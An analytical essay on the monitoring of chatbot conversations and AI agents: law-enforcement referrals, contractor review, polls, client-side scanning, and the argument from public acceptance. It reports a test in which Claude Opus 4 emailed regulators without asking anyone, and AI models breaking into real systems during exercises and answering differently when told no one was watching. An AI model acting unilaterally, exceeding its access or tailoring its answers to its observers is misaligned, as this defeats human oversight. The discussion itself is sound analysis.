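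OpenAI disclosed on 30 October that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not give the countries involved, the number of arrests or charges, or a figure for any earlier quarter.

ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so OpenAI referred roughly one in 4.5 million of them that quarter. That rate doesn't show how many innocent people had their conversations read. When danger is rare, most flags are wrong, so the staff probably read far more than 200 conversations to find the ones they referred.

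OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for the first half of 2026. In the following three months, the company made about seven times as many referrals on its own initiative. The page also lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, but American law requires companies to report such material when they find it.

OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August on condition that he wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. He must have been arrested around 20 June, before the quarter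 OpenAI was reporting on.

His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his side of the conversation. If so, investigators could not see whether ChatGPT had, for example, asked him to continue a story or encouraged him. Sending less of a conversation protects the user's privacy but can remove the context he needs to defend himself.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. According to Rijo, it has not committed to including the number of referrals by country. The most useful figures would be how many flagged conversations the staff read, how many they referred to the police, and how many of the people referred turned out to be dangerous. The last is hard to establish, because a person who does nothing after a police visit may have abandoned a real plan or never had one.

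### What the companies leave out

Cheon and colleagues compared chatbots with therapy, online posts and private messages to judge when a referral is justified. They took most of their criteria from American rules on when doctors, therapists and communications companies may break confidentiality to prevent harm, and added some of their own.

| How strict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Always required | The conversation reveals a risk of serious physical harm |
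| Always required | A person decides, on the basis of facts in the conversation |
| Always required | The company has published its procedure and the facts that count, such as a target or a weapon |
| Always required | It hands over only the information the police need |
| Required, with narrow exceptions | The danger is imminent |
| Required, with narrow exceptions | The target is identifiable |
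| Recommended | The company sends cases of self-harm to crisis services instead of the police |
| Recommended | It tells the user about the referral once the danger has passed |
| Recommended (for the state) | Separate rules govern the use of the conversation as grounds for punishment |

The exceptions cover cases such as a user who writes that he has bought a gun for an attack but hasn't chosen a place or date. A company could refer him if a reviewer concluded that he meant it and could realistically do it. A user who wrote "I want to kill them" in a burst of anger, with no sign of a target or preparations, would not qualify.

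In October 2026 Cheon and colleagues compared these conditions with 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. None of the six companies disclosed which facts lead to a referral or whether it tells users afterwards, and none required the target to be identifiable. Five promise in principle to notify users when a government asks for their data, but none promises to notify them of its own referrals.

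OpenAI came closest to meeting the conditions. It was the only company that limited referrals to imminent physical danger, and the only one that said people decide whether to make a referral. It had also said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. But its privacy policy allows it to share conversations with governments for purposes that include protecting property. Users would get very different ideas of what OpenAI might report depending on whether they read the safety notice or the privacy policy.

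Anthropic's privacy policy covers "serious harm to any person or to property", and its terms of service let it report users "at our sole discretion". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, adds that a Safeguards Team monitors use and may suspend accounts. Cheon and colleagues found no conditions in the policy for reporting anyone to outside authorities. They also found no statement from Anthropic that a person must approve a referral, although the Florida arrest report describes such a review. A company can evidently be more careful in practice than its published policy requires, but users can't rely on a review that the company hasn't committed to.

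The ratings involved some judgement. Three of the researchers scored all six companies on eight points each and agreed unanimously on 41 of the 48 scores. They first assumed that a company's broad privacy policy defined what it could report. Later they gave priority to documents specifically about referrals and rescored seven items. OpenAI's good result on imminent physical danger depends on that choice, because under the broader reading no company limited its referrals to such cases.

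Companies have some reason to be vague. They can't foresee every kind of danger, and a person planning an attack could learn from a published list to avoid mentioning a date. Cheon and colleagues reply that they want companies to disclose which facts count, not the detection software. They also argue that vague rules may discourage people from seeking help, but their evidence is mostly the studies of searches and Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures, which concerned government surveillance.

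### Project Lily

Some companies have people read chatbot conversations for reasons unrelated to safety. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed on 14 September that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies. One aim was to make the chatbot less likely to flatter users. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers to improve its models.

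The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it admits that some gets through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that the contractors can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. This summary sometimes shows roughly where the user lives and what they have used the chatbot for.

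Contextual integrity explains why a user might accept a safety reviewer who can send her conversation to the police but object to a contractor who doesn't know her name, even though the contractor is much less of a threat to her. The safety reviewer reads the conversation because something in it looked dangerous, while the contractor may read about her divorce only to help OpenAI improve its product.

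The early criticism was mostly about secrecy. One person who worked with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations. This person was guessing at what users believe, but OpenAI did little to refute it. Cox's publication, 404 Media, asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer until after the article came out, when it pointed to a help page. Constantin cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company collecting people's data must tell them at that time who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify anyone.

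As with the voice assistants in 2019, it is hard to tell whether the secrecy or the human readers bothered people more. Users could also object that a company profited from their confessions. Cheon and colleagues cite a study in which people's acceptance of sharing chatbot conversations depended on whether users consented and whether identifying details were removed. That suggests clearly asking permission would answer some of the objections, although a user can't remove every identifying detail from a long account of her life.

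### When the chatbot makes the report

In the cases above, software flagged a conversation and people decided what to do. In May 2025 Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes did both. The researchers placed the model in a fictional company, gave it access to email, and told it to act boldly in line with its values. In one example, the model found evidence that the company had falsified drug trial results, and it emailed government regulators without asking anyone.

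Many people objected when Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, described this behaviour on social media. Bowman deleted the post because readers were taking it out of context, and explained that the behaviour required unusual instructions and unusually free access to tools. The tests don't show that Claude would report someone in an ordinary chat. The Florida referral was different because, according to the arrest report, Anthropic's staff contacted the police rather than Claude doing so.

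An employee who reported a real fraud of this kind might be praised as a whistleblower. People may be less willing to accept such a report from a program because they expect a tool to serve its user. They may also doubt that a program can tell fraud from innocent files that look like it. The test gives some support to that doubt. The company and the fraud were both invented, so the model's email was in that sense a false positive, although the same evidence might have fooled a human employee. Without human review, nobody could have corrected the mistake before the report reached the regulators.

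### What Canadians want companies to report

The shooting in Tumbler Ridge prompted at least two polls about chatbot companies. The Angus Reid Institute, a Canadian pollster, asked 4,005 adults about chatbots between 11 and 17 March, about a month after the shooting. Its report, *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026), is mainly about teenagers.

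The question asked whether companies like OpenAI should be "legally required to report this to Canadian authorities or not" when someone uses a chatbot to discuss "illegal, or potentially illegal, topics". The Logic, a Canadian business and technology news site, asked its subscribers, "Do you support the federal government requiring that chatbot companies report suspected violence?" *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence* (El Shennawy, 2026) reported the results on 10 April.

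| | Angus Reid | The Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 4,005 adults from an online panel, weighted to match the population | Subscribers (number not given) |
| Yes | 32% "even if it's potentially illegal", 45% "if it's illegal" | 77% |
| No | 9% | 10% |
| Not sure | 15% | 13% |

The two "yes" answers in the Angus Reid poll also add up to 77%, but the match is a coincidence. The Logic asked about violence, while the Angus Reid question would also cover someone asking how to avoid tax. The Logic surveyed its subscribers rather than a sample of the public, and those who chose to answer may not be typical of subscribers.

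The Angus Reid question is ambiguous because discussing an illegal topic is usually legal. A respondent who chose "if it's illegal" might have meant that companies should report actual crimes, or that they should report any conversation about something against the law. The first reading would cover very few conversations, while the second would include those of crime novelists and law students. Companies also can't always tell whether something is illegal, since courts normally decide that. In practice, companies required to report illegal activity would have to report activity that looks illegal, and only 32% of respondents clearly supported that.

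Older people were much more likely to support reporting. Among people aged 55 and over, 43% of men and 46% of women wanted companies to report even potentially illegal activity, compared with 17% of men and 25% of women under 35. Younger people may use chatbots more and so have more to lose, but the published results don't show whether this explains the gap.

Neither poll can show how much the Tumbler Ridge shooting influenced people, because neither asked the same question beforehand. But both came within two months of the shooting, and the phrase "situations like this" reminded Angus Reid's respondents of a case in which a report might have saved lives. None of the answers mentioned the harmless people whom companies would also report. A pollster could test the effect by describing the shooting to half the sample and a novelist whom the police questioned over a draft chapter to the other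 half.

People want companies to report threats, but they don't trust those companies. Fewer than 1% of The Logic's respondents "greatly" trusted large technology and social media companies to protect their personal information. One reader felt "uneasy" about letting chatbot companies decide what counts as a suspected threat. Support for reporting doesn't imply support for scanning every conversation, since someone can reasonably want a company to report a planned shooting and still think it reads too much.

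### Scanning photos and private messages

The argument about chatbots repeats an older one about photos and messages. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos before uploading them to its iCloud storage service, by comparing each photo's digital fingerprint with those of known images of child sexual abuse. Apple's staff could look at the matching photos only after about 30 matches, and would then report the user if the images were illegal. Apple estimated that the chance of wrongly flagging an account was less than one in a trillion per year.

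As designed, this plan avoided much of what people dislike about monitoring. Human reviewers would see almost nobody's photos, and the software needed little understanding of context because it only had to recognise copies of known images. Security experts and civil liberties groups still objected strongly, warning that once the software was on people's phones, a government could make Apple search for other material, such as political images. Apple postponed the plan a month later and abandoned it in December 2022.

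Most of those critics were specialists, and the public may be more willing to accept scanning. In a 2023 study, Lisa Geierhaas and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Germans about software that scans files on people's own devices. Most would accept it to fight serious crimes such as child abuse and terrorism, but support dropped considerably for lesser offences such as drug use and tax evasion. This is another reason to be careful with a poll that asks only about "illegal" activity.

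Most of the Germans who supported scanning worried that someone would misuse it, and only 20% said they had no such concern. Geierhaas and colleagues warn against treating the results as permission to introduce scanning. The respondents accepted a risk in the hope of catching dangerous criminals, and they might change their minds if the software caught few of them or if a later government extended the list of crimes it looks for.

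In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law, which critics called "chat control", that could have forced companies to scan private messages for child sexual abuse. The hardest problem was end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, not the company that carries it. A company can scan such messages only on the user's device, as Apple had planned to do with photos, either before they are encrypted or after they are decrypted.

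The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude encrypted messages and limit compulsory scanning to people or groups under reasonable suspicion. In November 2025 the EU's governments agreed on a version of the law that dropped compulsory scanning. Companies had been scanning voluntarily under a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules, and the governments wanted to make it permanent. They then had to negotiate the final law with the Parliament.

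Under voluntary scanning, each company would decide how much to look for in Europeans' messages, much as chatbot companies do with their users' conversations. Critics could more easily object to the lack of clear rules than to companies being forced to read people's messages. A compulsory system could at least require a judge's approval and publish thresholds for reporting someone. Cheon and colleagues did not find such thresholds in any of the six chatbot companies' policies.

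### Learning from conversations without reading them

Companies also want to know what people do with chatbots in general, for example to discover a new kind of fraud. Anthropic developed a system called Clio, which it described in December 2024, to find such patterns without having staff read the conversations. It works in four steps:

1. Claude writes a short description of each conversation, such as "asks for help with a cover letter", and leaves out names and other private details.
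2. The system puts conversations with similar descriptions into groups.
3. Claude gives each group a title and a summary, and the system removes groups that contain too few people or still reveal something private.
4. The system arranges the groups into broader categories for staff to browse.

Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations and found that the most common use was developing web and mobile apps, which made up more than 10% of them. To test Clio, the researchers also ran it on invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Clio also helped Anthropic discover and block a network of accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. The pattern across the accounts looked like a violation, although no single conversation did.

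Someone who fears embarrassment is better off with this than with a contractor reading her conversation. It helps less if she fears the consequences, because software still processes everything she wrote, and the spam case shows that Anthropic can sometimes act against the people in a group. Even a summary without names could harm them. For example, an employer or government might find it useful to know that many users in one city were asking how to organise a strike.

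The privacy protections also depend on Claude following its instructions. It could describe a conversation wrongly or leave in a detail that identifies someone. Such mistakes are harder to notice because the system is designed so that people don't read the originals. Anthropic chooses the minimum group size and who may see the groups, so users have to trust it not to loosen those rules later.

Clio also can't replace the human readers in the cases above. A summary of what people talk about doesn't show whether a particular reply was too flattering, which is what the Project Lily contractors were judging. Because Clio hides small groups to protect privacy, it would also hide a single user who was planning a shooting. To find that person, a company has to examine individual conversations, and somebody has to read them if the company doesn't want to call the police based on software alone.

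## Whether public acceptance makes monitoring legitimate

A company that scans messages with software can truthfully tell most of its users that no employee will see what they wrote. Many users find that reassuring, and it is tempting to conclude that the company therefore has a better right to monitor them. The argument runs as follows:

1. People mind being watched by a machine less than being watched by a person.
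2. What people mind less harms them less.
3. Monitoring that harms people less is more legitimate.
4. So replacing human watchers with machines makes monitoring more legitimate.

"Legitimate" here has its normative sense. In the descriptive sense, a survey could settle the matter.

In the experiments, people minded monitoring by machines less than monitoring by humans only in some conditions, mainly when the monitoring gave them feedback. *Automation and the Fourth Amendment*, a legal article about the American limits on searches, concludes that internet users "sharply distinguish" between disclosing something to a human and to an automated system. That is easy to believe of people whose email provider scans their messages for spam, but it is weaker evidence about people whose bonuses depend on what the software finds.

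People's objections to monitoring are also an imperfect guide to how it harms them. An employee might miss a promotion because her firm's software wrongly marked her as unproductive, and if she never learns the reason, she can't object to it. Distress is a real harm, but measuring it leaves out harms that people don't know about.

Even harmless monitoring can be illegitimate. A neighbour who secretly opens, reads and reseals someone's letters may do no damage, but he has no right to do it. A tax inspector may cause great anxiety and still have the right to look at a taxpayer's accounts, because a law authorises the inspection and the taxpayer can appeal. Reducing the harm makes monitoring easier to justify, but it doesn't settle who may do it or who can stop it.

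### The case for letting machines read

A stronger defence of machine monitoring doesn't depend on how people feel about it. In *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, Posner (2005), then a federal appeals judge, defended the National Security Agency after Americans learned that it had been monitoring them outside the usual legal framework. He wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". He argued that a computer isn't sentient, so nobody learns anything when it searches messages for names or phone numbers, and that by discarding most of the data, it keeps intelligence officers from reading that data.

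Without software, an agency would have to read far less or hire far more people. According to an opinion article in The Washington Post, the American government received 126 million intelligence intercepts a day. At one minute each, reading them all would take 262,500 people working eight-hour days.

*Automation and the Fourth Amendment* agrees that people lose no privacy the law should recognise when only automated systems handle their information, but uses this to argue for more protection from the government. American courts have often held that people who reveal something to a third party give up their constitutional protection for it. People could lose that protection for every message they send if an email provider's software counts as a third party, but the police may still need a warrant if it doesn't. The claim that machines don't invade privacy can therefore support either more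 government access or less.

An automated search can also reveal less to people than a human search would. Taipale (2004) proposed separating what analysts know about behaviour from what they know about identity. For example, a program that searches bank records for signs of fraud could show an investigator the transactions of "customer 4471", reveal the name only after someone had authorised it, and log who looked at what. A detective who went through the same records by hand would see every customer's name, including the names of those who had done nothing suspicious.

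### A camera around every neck

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers much more extreme machine monitoring as a defence against technologies that could destroy civilisation. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there could be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his main example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

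Threatening punishment would not be enough, because a few people would use such a weapon even if they were certain to be caught. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so, which would mean over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. To stop them, states would have to detect their preparations.

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" (the Orwellian name is deliberate), a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can ask the wearer to explain or send the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. For 8 billion people,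 that is about $1.1 trillion a year.

Bostrom argues that the possibility of a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, is a reason for stronger surveillance. He thinks other reasons may outweigh it, and he does not recommend building a system to watch everyone. He acknowledges that such a system could help despots suppress rebellions and make people "more guarded and blandly conventional". *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical reply, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and questions the assumption that technology will keep advancing. If societies can avoid developing the most dangerous technologies, they have less need to watch everyone.

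Bostrom's case for the system doesn't depend on people liking it. He does expect that after losing a few cities, people would support drastic measures, including imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If such a policy could be justified at all, it would be because it saved millions of lives. Its popularity among frightened people would do little to justify it, especially to the innocent people it imprisoned.

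### What happens after the machine has read

Posner's claim covers only the machine's part of the process, and he explains that intelligence officers may then inspect the data the software selects. He thought the only valid reason to forbid this was the fear that officials would use the data to blackmail or intimidate political enemies. He considered that danger remote because the American government had become "a sieve" that could not keep interesting secrets for long. The Snowden disclosures partly support his view, but the public learned about PRISM only after it had been running for years. Leaks could also expose the private messages that the government stores.

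The sociologist Kieran Healy doubted that agencies would limit themselves to the monitoring they needed. Posner took the growth of domestic spying as a sign of gaps in the country's defences, but Healy (2005) suggested in *Posner forgets himself* that "bureaucratic snoops" tend to want to watch everyone because they can.

Automated monitoring can still harm the people it watches, because its flags can lead to human action very quickly. The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies* describes how a man named Upchurch reached a $35,000 settlement with the officer who arrested him. The article blames Flock Safety, a system that scans vehicles, compares them with a nationwide database and sends alerts to armed officers within seconds.

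Bostrom's Panopticon would also need people to act on its alerts. If the AI wrongly flagged each wearer only once a year, freedom officers would look into the lives of about 22 million innocent people every day.

A person may also read the data long after the machine has collected them. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* explains that American police can search stored footage after an incident as well as respond to live alerts. Just Tech's *You Are a Warrant Away from Incrimination* notes that data from a digital pacemaker have already been used as evidence against its owner in a criminal case. A patient who says she doesn't mind her pacemaker sending readings to her doctor is probably judging only that use, and the company or the police may find another use for the data in ten years.

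Some objections to monitoring remain even if nobody ever reads what it collects. Bostrom suggests that a state could build a surveillance system in advance and keep it on standby, since it might need one within days of a dangerous discovery. He admits this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the authorities could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might obey the rules for many years, but the cameras would still be there when someone less scrupulous took over.

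In the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time without having to answer to the slave. A family with a switched-off government camera in the bedroom is in a similar position if officials alone decide whether it stays off. The family may not feel intruded on, and a survey of how it feels to be watched would miss the problem because nobody is watching them.

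Technical limits can reduce this power. Bostrom describes a system that works only when several independent parties give permission and shows each decision-maker only the information she needs. He leaves open how likely such a system is in practice. It would also matter who chose those parties, since the system would not much constrain a government that could replace them at will.

### How a court divided up the intrusion

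The British government used an argument close to Posner's in a case about bulk interception, in which intelligence agencies collect large numbers of communications and search them for threats. It said that the only meaningful interference with people's rights could have occurred when communications were selected for examination. The European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021) rejected this view and divided the process into four stages:

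| Stage | What happens | Who mainly does it |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | The agency collects and initially stores the communications of many people, most of no interest to it | Machines |
| Searching | Software looks for "selectors", such as a particular email address | Machines |
| Examination | An analyst looks at the communications that matched | People |
| Use | The agency keeps the results, writes reports or shares them with other agencies | People |

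The judges held that the right to respect for private life and correspondence applies at every stage, and that the interference grows as the process continues. Collecting messages and immediately discarding some of them is not a particularly serious interference. Storing information about someone's private life is an interference even if nobody uses it or only a computer can make sense of it. Safeguards are most needed when the agency analyses information about a particular person or an analyst examines the content of messages.

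This partly supports the case for machine monitoring. An agency that discards nearly everything it collects before anyone reads it intrudes less than one whose analysts read it all. But the judges treated that as a difference of degree, while Posner had said that processing by a machine does not invade privacy at all.

The judges also recognised that software can reveal things that no single message does. In bulk, records of who contacted whom, when and from where can show a person's friends, movements and habits in intimate detail. The judges were therefore not persuaded that collecting such records is necessarily less intrusive than collecting the messages. A program can easily reconstruct someone's life from thousands of phone records, which a human analyst might not have the patience to do.

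The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) points out that an earlier judgment in the same case had treated access to the data as a separate, further interference. The 2021 judgment made it part of one gradual process. This has the advantage of covering the automated stages, but it may understate how much changes for the writer of the messages when a person starts reading them.

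The court allowed bulk interception but required "end-to-end safeguards", meaning that someone must assess at each stage whether the measures are necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the start, and independent bodies must supervise it and review it afterwards. Vrancken's (2022) commentary on the judgment explains that parts of the British system violated the rights to privacy and freedom of expression. One fault was that a minister issued the warrants.

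None of these requirements depends on how people feel about machines or analysts. Public opinion would have been a poor test because the judges accepted that states need to keep much of this work secret, and people can't meaningfully approve of a system when they don't know what it does. The judges also warned that secret surveillance could undermine or even destroy democracy "under the cloak of defending" it, which could happen even if most people were comfortable with the surveillance.

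### A million dollars' worth of watching

The argument from acceptance also relies on the assumption that a machine will watch the same people, for the same amount of time, as the person it replaces. In practice, a machine is so much cheaper that its owner can watch many more people.

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which police had used a GPS tracker to follow a suspect's car for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following someone for a month took so many agents that the police would do it only in an unusually important case.

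Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated the value of this practical protection in dollars. They assumed that police need five cars, with one agent in each, to follow a car secretly. At $50 an hour for each agent and $5 for each car, the team costs $275 an hour. A GPS tracker needs agents only to install and remove it, and a phone company can supply a phone's location without any agents in the field. The last column shows how many people a police force could follow for 28 days with $1 million.

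| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days | People followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $184,800 | 5 |
| One car and a radio beeper | $105.30 | $70,760 | 14 |
| GPS tracker | $0.36 | $240 | 4,166 |
| Phone location (Sprint) | $0.04 | $30 | 33,333 |

These figures leave out the cost of equipment and of analysing the data, and the phone price dates from 2009. Analysis would once have been a serious limit. If an agent spent an hour a day on each person's movements, the $1 million would cover only 609 people with GPS or 699 with phone data. Trackers made the data cheap to collect, but the police still had to pay people to analyse it. Analysis software removes most of that cost too. According to The Flaw, Flock's system scans 20 billion vehicles a month, nearly 60 for every person in the United States.

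Bankston and Soltani propose that courts should treat a new technique as a violation of people's reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs less than a tenth as much as the old one. Under this rule, GPS tracking would be a violation but tracking with a beeper would not. They admit that a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Critics could object that the rule punishes the police for being efficient. Bankston and Soltani reply that efficiency is welcome, but that a sudden, large increase in police power needs new legal limits to replace the practical ones.

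In a 2007 ruling on GPS tracking, Posner wrote that technological progress threatens privacy by allowing surveillance that used to be too expensive. He thought that mass tracking of vehicles might raise a constitutional question even if it were merely "an efficient alternative to hiring another 10 million police officers". This concern is hard to reconcile with his earlier confidence about machines, unless the danger comes from what the government can do with the results.

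Experiments that compare human and automated monitoring deliberately hold the amount of monitoring constant, so they can't measure how people would react if automation increased it. In Schlund and Zitek's call-centre study, the algorithm and the person both analysed a sample of each employee's calls. A real company might switch to an algorithm so that it could analyse every call. The participants rated how a change of watcher would feel, but few employers would buy the software only to make that change.

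Monitoring that bothers each person much less can still cause more distress in total if it covers many more people. Suppose everyone the police followed later found out, and people minded a GPS tracker only a tenth as much as a team of agents. With $1 million, the police could follow 5 people with agents or 4,166 with trackers, and the trackers would cause about 83 times as much distress in total. The police might also catch more criminals with the trackers, or they might leave most of the budget unspent. But an authority that claims machines are less harmful has to count everyone the machines watch.

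### Accepted and acceptable

Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, takes up philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel's warning about "the danger of equating acceptance with acceptability". In Taebi's terms, a community accepts a technology if it approves of it or merely tolerates it, but whether the technology is acceptable is a moral question. A survey can't answer that question by itself, because someone still has to explain why people's tolerance makes the technology morally acceptable.

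People may accept something because they don't know what it is. Taebi describes a company that asked communities in Louisiana to nominate sites for a "chemical facility" without telling them that it would enrich uranium. The communities apparently nominated some. Similarly, a chatbot user who accepts "automated safety systems" may not know that staff can read what the systems flag.

Others accept monitoring because they have no real alternative. A student who needs a qualification can't easily refuse the exam software her university has chosen, and someone who must report to work tomorrow may click "agree" without really consenting. People also adapt to monitoring, as the resigned respondents in Hutchinson and colleagues' survey seem to have done. If resignation counted as approval, an authority could make its monitoring legitimate by continuing it until people gave up complaining.

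Payment also makes acceptance harder to interpret. Taebi considers it fair to compensate people who bear a risk for the benefit of others, but the same payment can become a bribe. An insurer that gives a discount to customers who wear a fitness tracker may be sharing its savings with them. But if the ordinary price rises until poorer customers can't afford to refuse, the number who wear the tracker reflects their income more than their views on privacy.

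It also matters whose acceptance a survey measures. At the Louisiana site, the company consulted communities farther away and ignored those that would be closest to the plant. Polls about monitoring can have the same problem when they survey everyone about a burden that falls on a few. Suppose a university has 1,000 students and its exam software wrongly flags 50 of them, nearly all from a group of 100 with darker skin. If the other 900 approve of the software, it has 90% support, but most of those 900 have little to fear from its errors, and their approval can't make up for the unfairness to the students with darker skin.

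Taebi worries that rich countries could send their nuclear waste to poorer ones that accept it because they need the money. Bulk interception raises a different international problem, because agencies often use it to monitor people abroad who have no vote in the agencies' own countries. A British majority in favour of intercepting foreigners' messages would be accepting a loss of privacy for other people.

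Acceptance becomes even less informative when companies and governments try to produce it. Taebi cites a proposal to use marketing to give new technologies the best chance of a successful introduction. Zimmer (2026), in *Consigning Technology Acceptance to History*, notes that a field called "acceptance management" has emerged, although scholars have criticised the idea of technology acceptance since the 1970s. An employer could raise approval of its monitoring software by giving it a friendly name and a cartoon face, without changing what the software records or who gets fired.

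### What acceptance is good for

Acceptance still matters, because embarrassment, anxiety and the feeling of being controlled are among the harms that monitoring causes, and researchers can hardly learn about them without asking people. If an algorithm makes patients less ashamed to discuss their drinking, that is a benefit. But the absence of these feelings does not prove that nothing else is wrong with the monitoring.

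Complaints may be more informative than approval. Ignorance, resignation and the lack of an alternative tend to make monitoring look more acceptable than it is, so opposition that persists despite them deserves attention. People can also object out of misunderstanding, but their reasons are usually easy to check. If a student says that exam software flags her for looking at the ceiling, her university can test that claim.

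Taebi gives three reasons to include the views of the people affected in any moral assessment. They have a right to know about risks that others impose on them and to have a say in those risks. A democracy has to take account of people with different values. And the people affected know things about their own circumstances that experts don't. A pharmacist like Lannie Duong knows why some appointments run long, and the software's designers may never have considered those reasons.

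The right to a say can't give each person a veto. If any driver could veto traffic cameras, there would be none, and the worst drivers would probably be the first to object. Societies therefore make such decisions collectively, through representatives whom people can vote out. Public support matters a great deal in that process, but a popular law can still violate the rights of a minority, and courts exist partly to prevent this.

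Monitoring that people reject is also hard to operate. *How to Weigh Values in Value Sensitive Design*, a study of smart electricity meters, warns that projects can fail if their designers neglect the values people care about. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, a review of research, reports that health agencies need popular support to collect data, and that fear of infection made health surveillance more acceptable during the COVID-19 pandemic. People agreed to that surveillance only for the emergency, so a government that wanted to keep the system afterwards would need to ask them again.

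*Creating 'Local Publics'* observes that people have come to regard a decision about a new technology as legitimate only if the local community finds the technology acceptable. This is legitimacy in the descriptive sense, a matter of what people believe, but those beliefs have practical consequences. Residents who think the police had no right to install cameras may stop reporting crimes or giving evidence, which is help the cameras can't replace.

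Taebi recommends combining people's opinions with moral principles through wide reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosopher John Rawls introduced. People using this method compare their judgements about particular cases with general principles and broader moral theories, and revise any of them until they fit together. Suppose the residents of a town accept cameras that read number plates to find stolen cars, but object when they learn that the police could use the same records to see who visited an abortion clinic. Their objection suggests a principle that the police should use the records only to find stolen cars. When they apply that principle, they may realise that the police don't need to keep the plate numbers of cars that nobody has stolen, and ask for the system to delete them at once. A pollster who asked only whether they accepted the cameras would have recorded their acceptance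 but missed these limits on it.

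## AI systems that monitor other AI systems

AI companies also use monitoring software to check AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing code, browsing websites or filling in forms. An agent leaves a transcript of what it read, how it reasoned and what it did. A company can run thousands of agents at once, so its staff can read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts.

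In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had searched about 481 million transcripts after finding four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error gave it to them. To find similar cases, Anthropic first scanned the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged.

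If people had done the second step at three minutes per transcript, it would have taken 460,000 hours, or a year's work for about 230 people. Some transcripts would have needed far more than three minutes, since the runs in which the break-ins occurred each lasted 10 to 34 hours.

### Software flags, people review

Monitoring usually works much as it does for chatbot conversations. A program that is cheap to run searches everything, a more capable model examines what it flags, and people read the few cases that still look serious. Again, nearly all of what the first program flags is harmless. The four incidents involved seven runs, so at most about one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts came from a break-in.

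Some monitors act before anyone has reviewed the case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that checks whether a model's actions look like attempts to escape a test environment. When one does, the classifier blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. A student would have good reason to complain if exam software ended her exam this way. But when the classifier stops an AI test by mistake, the company usually loses only some computing time, so it can tolerate many more false positives. A mistaken stop does more harm if an agent is halfway through paying a firm's staff.

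People also find problems without a monitor flagging them. The safeguards Anthropic lists in a risk report include staff noticing odd behaviour in their ordinary work and outside users reporting it.

### What carries over from research on people

People fear judgement and feel a loss of autonomy when they are the ones being watched. Software that monitors a coding agent isn't watching the public, so these feelings are weak evidence of whether people would approve of it. Someone who prefers an algorithm to analyse her sleep may still want a human engineer to check the AI that manages her town's water supply.

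AI models can behave differently depending on who will see the results. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in one of the break-ins, more readily admitted possible harm when Anthropic questioned it and said that no outside observer would see its answers. Investigators can therefore get different answers depending on what they tell a model about the audience. This isn't evidence that the model is embarrassed, although the same behavior in a person would look like an attempt to make a good impression.

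People's opinions of a monitor's competence are more likely to carry over to AI that monitors other AI. In the Cornell experiment on harassing comments, participants questioned an AI moderator's decision more than a human moderator's when the case was ambiguous. Whether an AI agent acted recklessly is often ambiguous too. But people might expect software to understand other software better than it understands them.

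Many of Pan and colleagues' participants considered an algorithm impartial, but they might be less sure of an AI monitor's impartiality if the company that built it had also built the agent it monitors. Bigman and colleagues found less outrage at discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. If the same is true of oversight, a company could face less anger when an AI monitor misses something dangerous than when an employee does, and so have less reason to improve the monitor.

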